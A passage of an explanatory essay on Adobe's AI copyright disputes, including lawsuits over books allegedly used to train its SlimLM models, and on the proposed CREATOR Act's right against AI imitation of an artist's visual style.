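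Rao's testimony may still be literally accurate, because the contributors had licensed their pictures to Adobe. But someone who types a request into Midjourney can't consent on behalf of the artists whose work trained it. This is a small problem under Rao's view of the law, since he considered training transformative and the output a new image. It is a bigger problem for Adobe's marketing, which presented Firefly as more respectful of artists than models trained on scraped pictures.

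Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor of copyright and advertising law, similarly told Bloomberg that the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, but that they undermined the idea that it was different from competing services. She added that Adobe didn't have to reveal its training data as long as it wasn't misleading consumers. None of the eight White House promises required Adobe to reveal that data either. Narayen complained on Decoder about his competitors' transparency a month after Bloomberg's report.

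### The lawsuits over books

The copyright suits against Adobe concern text. In December 2025, Elizabeth Lyon, an Oregon author of writing guides, filed a proposed class action accusing Adobe of training SlimLM on pirated books, including hers. SlimLM is a family of small language models that Adobe built to help people with documents on mobile devices. Adobe denied the allegations. It said it had trained SlimLM on SlimPajama-627B, an open-source dataset that the AI company Cerebras released in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Adobe faces class action lawsuit after allegedly misusing authors work*.

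The authors' case depends on what SlimPajama contained. The novelist E. Molly Tanzer, who sued Adobe in May 2026, traces the dataset's history in her complaint, *Tanzer v. Adobe Inc* (2026). In 2020 Shawn Presser copied about 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik and named the collection Books3. Together AI included Books3 in the larger dataset RedPajama, which Cerebras cleaned and shortened to make SlimPajama. By October 2023 Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, had taken Books3 down over reported copyright infringement. Adobe's paper on SlimLM appeared in November 2024.

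If that history is right, Adobe's reply doesn't answer the main complaint, because Cerebras couldn't grant the authors' permission by releasing the dataset. This matters after the Anthropic ruling because a court could accept that training is fair use and still hold a company liable for the copies it acquired. Adobe can argue that its case is different, since Anthropic itself downloaded books from pirate libraries, while Adobe says it used a dataset another company had published.

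Another author made similar claims in *Kleiner v. Adobe* (2026), and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley took on both cases. Adobe has since filed its answer to the consolidated complaint. *Lyon v. Adobe*, a page on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, describes the answer as holding "no surprises."

Tanzer also accuses Adobe of using pirated books to help Nvidia train its Nemotron language models. Adobe announced in March 2024 that it was building datasets for those models with its tool for extracting text from PDFs. Tanzer estimates that Nvidia used the equivalent of about 1.9 million books, and argues that that many could only have come from pirates, since nobody has announced a licence on that scale. But her estimate is based on a model that Nvidia released in February 2024, before Adobe's announcement, so it is weak evidence of what Adobe handled.

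Authors suing Nvidia made a more direct allegation in November 2026. Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026) quotes a report that Nvidia shared pirated books with Adobe during a project involving 250 million PDF pages. The authors allege only "on information and belief", without direct knowledge, that their own books were among them. The quoted report includes no response from Adobe.

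Tanzer overstates her case when she treats Adobe's payments to Firefly contributors as an admission that it must also pay authors. A company can buy a licence to avoid an uncertain legal fight, which is roughly how Rao explained Firefly. Tanzer's comparison is still damaging, because Adobe paid for the pictures in Firefly, which it sells to artists, while its account of SlimLM mentions a free dataset and no payment to writers.

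In April 2026 a union pension fund filed a derivative suit on Adobe's behalf against Narayen, Anil Chakravarthy and other executives and directors (SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026)). Any damages would go to the company. The fund argues that the executives breached their duty to Adobe by training its models on copyrighted works, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Consolidated copyright complaint v. Adobe in Lyon lawsuit filed* (2026). In August the fund and the plaintiff in a second shareholder suit asked Judge Charles Breyer to combine their cases (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Plaintiffs in SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust & Hirschberger seek to consolidate* (2026)). Proving that Adobe infringed copyright will not be enough to win, because executives are liable in such a suit only if they failed in their own duties to the company.

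## How would a right against AI imitation of an artist's style work?

Adobe's proposed right against imitation concerns what users get out of a model, unlike the lawsuits over books, which are about the material companies put into one. Anybody can type an illustrator's name into an image generator and get a new picture that looks like her work. If it doesn't copy a particular picture of hers, she usually has no copyright claim.

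Copyright protects the way an artist expresses an idea in a particular work, but it doesn't cover a style that runs through many works. If an illustrator paints a fox in a yellow raincoat, using flat colours and heavy outlines, other people can't sell copies of that fox, but they can paint a heron in the same style. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024) that the elements of a style are usually hard to define apart from a particular work.

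*Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Rao thought this gap had done little harm until recently because imitating a style closely took so much skill and time. Generative AI removed that obstacle. One artist told the Copyright Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her style.

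### From the FAIR Act to the CREATOR Act

In his July 2023 Senate testimony, Rao proposed a federal right to sue people who "intentionally and commercially" use AI to impersonate an artist's work. He wanted it to include statutory damages, which are set by law, so artists wouldn't have to prove how many sales they had lost. He told Axios (2023) that Adobe came up with the idea after talking to creators who used its products.

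Adobe set out the proposal more fully in *The FAIR Act* on 12 September 2023. Rao, as quoted in The Fashion Law, wanted artists to remain free to explore someone else's style, build on it and sell the results under their own names. He was targeting people who typed an artist's name into a prompt and "passed off the output" for money. McKay explained in *Adobe Proposes New FAIR Act to Protect Artists in Age of AI* that the act would not cover accidental resemblance.

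In December 2024, Adobe published *An artist's style is precious* (2024), which welcomed Representative Darrell Issa's *Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act* (2024). The bill would have amended federal trademark law, which already forbids sellers to confuse buyers about who made or approved a product. Courts would have presumed confusion whenever a seller used a "digital replica" of a living person's identifying characteristics. These included distinctive characteristics of the person's creative works, so a style could qualify. But the replica had to be identical to or "substantially indistinguishable" from the original characteristic, and the bill exempted works that were mainly artistic rather than commercial.

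Adobe evidently wanted more protection for style than this. *Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, an Adobe-sponsored Axios article, presents Issa's bill as protection for likeness and voice, and separately calls for a broader right over signature styles. Issa's bill expired two weeks after he introduced it, when that Congress ended.

Representative Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, introduced the *CREATOR Act* (2026) on 2 June 2026 with two Democrats, Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee. Adobe championed it, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*. The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists two more cosponsors added on 23 June and no votes. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

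The better-known NO FAKES Act has moved further. It would give everyone a property right in their own voice and visual likeness, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*), and lawmakers were still debating it in late November (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The bill could help a singer whose voice somebody has cloned, but it doesn't explicitly cover a painter's style.

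### What the CREATOR Act covers

The CREATOR Act would give artists control over "stylistic impersonations" of their work. To qualify, a picture must be made, at least in material part, by AI that someone intentionally prompted, configured or marketed to emulate an artist's distinctive visual characteristics. It must also reproduce a combination of those characteristics in a way likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about who made or approved it, or to affect the market for the artist's work.

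The distinctive characteristics are visual elements that, taken together, appear consistently in the artist's published work and the public associates with her. An illustrator couldn't claim watercolour or heavy outlines, but she might be able to claim the way she always combines them with a certain palette and certain faces. The bill leaves genres, artistic movements and common styles free for everyone to use.

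A person who sells or distributes the picture is liable only if he knew that it met this definition or deliberately avoided finding out. This could be hard to prove, because the definition includes a judgement about the artist's market. A seller might admit that he had asked for the artist's style but insist that he never expected the picture to take work away from her.

The bill covers still images, including photographs, paintings and graphic design, but excludes film, video and sound. An artist would hold the right for life and for ten years after her death. Her heirs could then renew it five years at a time, up to 50 years after her death.

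Websites that host users' pictures don't have to search for impersonations. They avoid liability if they promptly remove a picture once the artist sends a valid notice and have a policy for closing repeat offenders' accounts. The person who posted the picture can object under penalty of perjury. The site may then restore it after 10 to 14 business days, unless the artist has gone to court.

### Twenty posters

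Suppose a seller types an illustrator's name into a general-purpose image generator and sells 20 of the resulting designs as posters. If the illustrator wins in court, she can claim either her losses and the seller's profits or statutory damages of $10,000 to $100,000 per work, which is $200,000 to $2 million for 20 designs. For willful violations with intentional targeting, the range is $50,000 to $150,000 per work, or $1 million to $3 million in total. The statutory amounts appear to depend on the number of designs rather than the number of posters sold.

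It is unclear which sellers would get the lower range. That range already requires a commercial actor who intentionally imitated the artist, and a seller who typed the artist's name seems to fit the higher range too.

The illustrator's main difficulty would be proving what the seller typed. The bill treats a prompt that refers to her as evidence of intent, but she won't have seen the prompt. McKay warned in 2023 that such a law might harm privacy by leading AI companies to store everybody's prompts. The CREATOR Act doesn't require them to do so. Her lawyers could demand the seller's records, and if he had deleted them, a shop listing that advertised posters "in the style of" the illustrator would be useful evidence.

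Changing the facts changes the result:

| What happens instead | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user posts the pictures free | Possible liability, but no statutory damages | Posting is public distribution; both damages ranges require commercial exploitation |
| The picture mocks the illustrator's style | No liability, unless someone exploits it commercially to mislead buyers | The bill excludes parody that comments on the artist or her style |
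| Somebody draws the imitation by hand | No liability | The bill covers only pictures made in material part with AI |
| A company builds and advertises a tool for copying her | Liability | The company both configured the tool for imitation and promoted it that way |

The parody exclusion would not cover a cartoonist who borrowed the illustrator's style to mock a senator, because he would not be commenting on the illustrator or her style. He would have to rely on the separate exclusion for commentary and criticism, or on the First Amendment.

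The provision on tools also has gaps. It covers only products marketed "for commercial distribution," so a hobbyist who gives away a model built to copy one artist may not be covered. And since the bill sets damages per picture, it is unclear what a company would owe for a tool when customers make the pictures.

Creative Lives in Progress' *Will the CREATOR Act protect artists from AI theft?* illustrates the gap in the law with the "Ghiblification" craze, in which people used AI to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The CREATOR Act might do little about such pictures. It defines an artist as a human individual, so a claim would have to concern the publicly recognised style of a person, such as the director Hayao Miyazaki, rather than the studio's house style. Users who posted the pictures for free would owe no statutory damages. The company behind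 the image generator would be liable only if it had both configured and advertised its system to imitate a specific artist.

### Adobe's description of the bill

Adobe's post *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* describes a bill aimed at people who deliberately use AI "to fake an artist's identity for commercial gain." But the bill's text covers public distribution as well as commercial exploitation, and defines distribution as making a work available "whether for sale or otherwise."

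The definition also doesn't require anyone to fake an identity. If the seller labelled every poster "made with AI, not by the artist," no reasonable buyer would be misled, but the posters could still take sales from her, and that would be enough to meet the definition. Content Credentials recording the use of AI would therefore not be a defence.

Adobe also promises that the bill doesn't restrict "fan work," though the list of exclusions doesn't mention it. A fan's AI picture may be safe because it misleads nobody and doesn't affect the artist's sales, or because it comments on her work. But being a fan doesn't by itself protect someone who posts hundreds of convincing imitations.

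The bill might not cover Adobe's main example. Fabiola Lara, an illustrator in Philadelphia, says she supports the bill, and Adobe reports that an AI platform approached her with generated imitations of her work to show off its technology. If the company sent the imitations only to her, it didn't distribute them publicly, so she would have to argue that a sales pitch was commercial exploitation. If the platform was a general-purpose system, she would also have to show that the protection for its developer didn't apply.

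In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Beth Van Duyne, Louise Pentland said that no existing frameworks "can defend against AI-driven style imitation," but the Copyright Office had found several that might. Federal law already forbids passing off, or selling your goods as somebody else's. State laws on publicity rights may protect a style that the public closely identifies with a performer. An artist may also have a copyright claim if the AI reproduces protected parts of a particular work.

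Given these remedies, the Office did not recommend adding style to a federal law on digital replicas "at this time," though it was willing to reconsider if those remedies proved inadequate. It also thought there were good policy reasons not to let people own a style, which is its main disagreement with Adobe. If the imitation misleads buyers, the illustrator may already have a case, and the CREATOR Act would mainly add takedowns and fixed damages. Existing law gives her much less help when the seller is honest about the imitation, and there the bill would give her a new power to stop competition from AI pictures that merely look like hers.

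### Should anyone own a style?

Several artists' representatives think the new power is justified. The Graphic Artists Guild welcomed the bill, as did the PLUS Coalition, an image-licensing group. The photographer Andrew Scrivani, who has been part of the Content Authenticity Initiative since it began, said AI could now mimic a photographer's visual identity "with alarming precision."

Legal commentators have been more doubtful. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Politico that some elements of a style belong to a whole genre while others identify one person (Mak, 2026, *Congress wants artists to own their aesthetic*). Mark Lee, an intellectual property lawyer, thought the ambiguity would make the law unenforceable (Landymore, *New Law Would Give Artists Sweeping Protections Against AI Stealing Their Work*).

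Lee's conclusion is too strong. A jury could recognise an imitation of Keith Haring's outlined dancing figures, especially if it had seen a prompt that named him. Van Duyne told Axios that she had this sort of ordinary observer in mind. But a jury would have more trouble with an illustrator whose work resembles that of fifty others, or who changes her style from one commission to the next. The law would therefore work best for famous artists and do little for a beginner whose style the public doesn't yet associate with her.

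*Copping My Style* (Smith, 2026) compares the bill to the "Blurred Lines" case, in which Marvin Gaye's estate sued Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams over a song that, in Smith's view, copied the general style of one of Gaye's rather than its melody. Smith feared that artists' heirs would go looking for people to sue. The CREATOR Act guards against some of this. It doesn't cover music, and it excludes work that humans make without deliberately targeting an artist, so an illustrator who unknowingly absorbed someone's influence would be safe. People who routinely use AI face a greater risk of speculative lawsuits, since they may have to produce their prompts to show that they weren't targeting anyone.

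Companies could also end up owning the rights to artists' styles. Landymore asked whether Disney might use the law to tighten its control over its intellectual property. Under the bill, Disney couldn't be an "artist", but it could buy an artist's right outright. For voices and likenesses, the Copyright Office had advised Congress to ban such sales and limit most licences to perhaps five or ten years, since people with little bargaining power might sign away too much early in their careers. The CREATOR Act has no similar safeguard. Read literally, it could require an illustrator who had sold her right to get the new owner's permission before publishing AI pictures in her own style.

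The speech objection applies to both the exclusions and the takedown system. Grimmelmann warned that without a fair use exception, the law could punish someone who started from an artist's style and made something much more original. The bill preserves speech that the First Amendment protects, but a user might have to go to court to show that his picture qualifies.

Before that, a website might already have removed it. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) explained that the NO FAKES Act would also require platforms to take down unauthorised replicas. Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Tell Congress* (2026) that the bill would create "another layer of internet censorship." The risk is probably greater with style, because a moderator can recognise a famous face but can't tell from a picture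 what prompt somebody typed. Under the CREATOR Act, the artist's notice doesn't have to mention AI.

The bill penalizes careless notices. A person who knowingly misrepresents a picture as an impersonation must pay the user's losses and legal fees, plus at least $5,000 in statutory damages. Failing to make a reasonable evaluation first can count as knowing misrepresentation. These penalties should deter mass complaints, but they may also worry an honest artist who cannot see the prompt.

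Artists also have to pay for their own lawsuits. The bill provides legal fees for victims of false notices but not for artists who win. A lawyer might take the poster case for a share of the damages, since even the minimum award would be $200,000. A lawyer is unlikely to do the same for a free post, because the illustrator would have to prove her losses or settle for an order to remove the picture. For most artists, the takedown notice would probably be the useful part of the law. Clarke told Axios that she wanted an independent arbitrator to evaluate claims, which might help artists who can't afford to sue, but the bill doesn't create one.

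Bambauer and Woods (2026), in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, predicted that bills of this general kind would almost certainly fail because American law has long been hostile to moral rights, such as an artist's right to control attribution. They published before the CREATOR Act appeared. The Act may avoid some of that hostility because it offers a property right that artists can license and sell, which is more familiar to American lawyers.

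### Who is liable, and who isn't

From the start, Adobe has wanted the user of an AI tool to be liable rather than its maker. In written answers to Senator Thom Tillis (2023), Rao said that the person who misused the tool should be held accountable, and that contracts between users and providers should typically settle whether the toolmaker was also responsible. Meyer observed that this would benefit Adobe and its peers.

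The CREATOR Act makes much the same division. The developer of a general-purpose system is liable only if it configured the system to imitate a specifically identified artist and expressly marketed it for that purpose. No one can sue under the Act solely over training data, though other laws still apply. Adobe would therefore face almost no risk if an ordinary Firefly user imitated an illustrator.

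There is a good argument for this. A general image generator can imitate thousands of people, and its developer doesn't choose whom users name or whether they sell the results. If developers were liable for everything their systems could do, they might block a lot of harmless work. But the CREATOR Act gives them no reason to take even easy precautions. The Copyright Office noted in 2024 that OpenAI had designed its DALL-E 3 image generator to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, but the bill would give a company no extra protection for doing this.

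Under another clause, a model's ability to imitate an artist is not in itself evidence that the developer trained it on her work. Unlike the neighbouring clause on training data, this one isn't expressly limited to lawsuits under the Act, so a developer might cite it against an artist who was using the resemblance to support a copyright claim. She could reply that the bill also has a provision against limiting copyright protection, and a court would have to reconcile the two.

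The bill would also override state laws that impose liability for stylistic impersonation, while preserving state claims over likeness and deceptive business practices. States probably could not make toolmakers pay for such impersonations. Van Duyne told Axios that technology platforms largely supported the bill because one federal system was easier to follow than many state ones. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose board Rao had once chaired, also praised it.

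Smith suspected that Adobe hoped to make money by licensing artists' styles, though he noted that the company hadn't said so when promoting the bill. But Rao had told the Senate in 2023 that Adobe was exploring this. People would subscribe to an artist who had worked with an AI model to reproduce her style, then pay to make their own pictures in it. Adobe was already testing such a model with creators. A legal right over style would make those subscriptions easier to sell, because customers would have less freedom to imitate the artist without paying. Artists could also earn money from the subscriptions, which Rao described as a new source of income for them.
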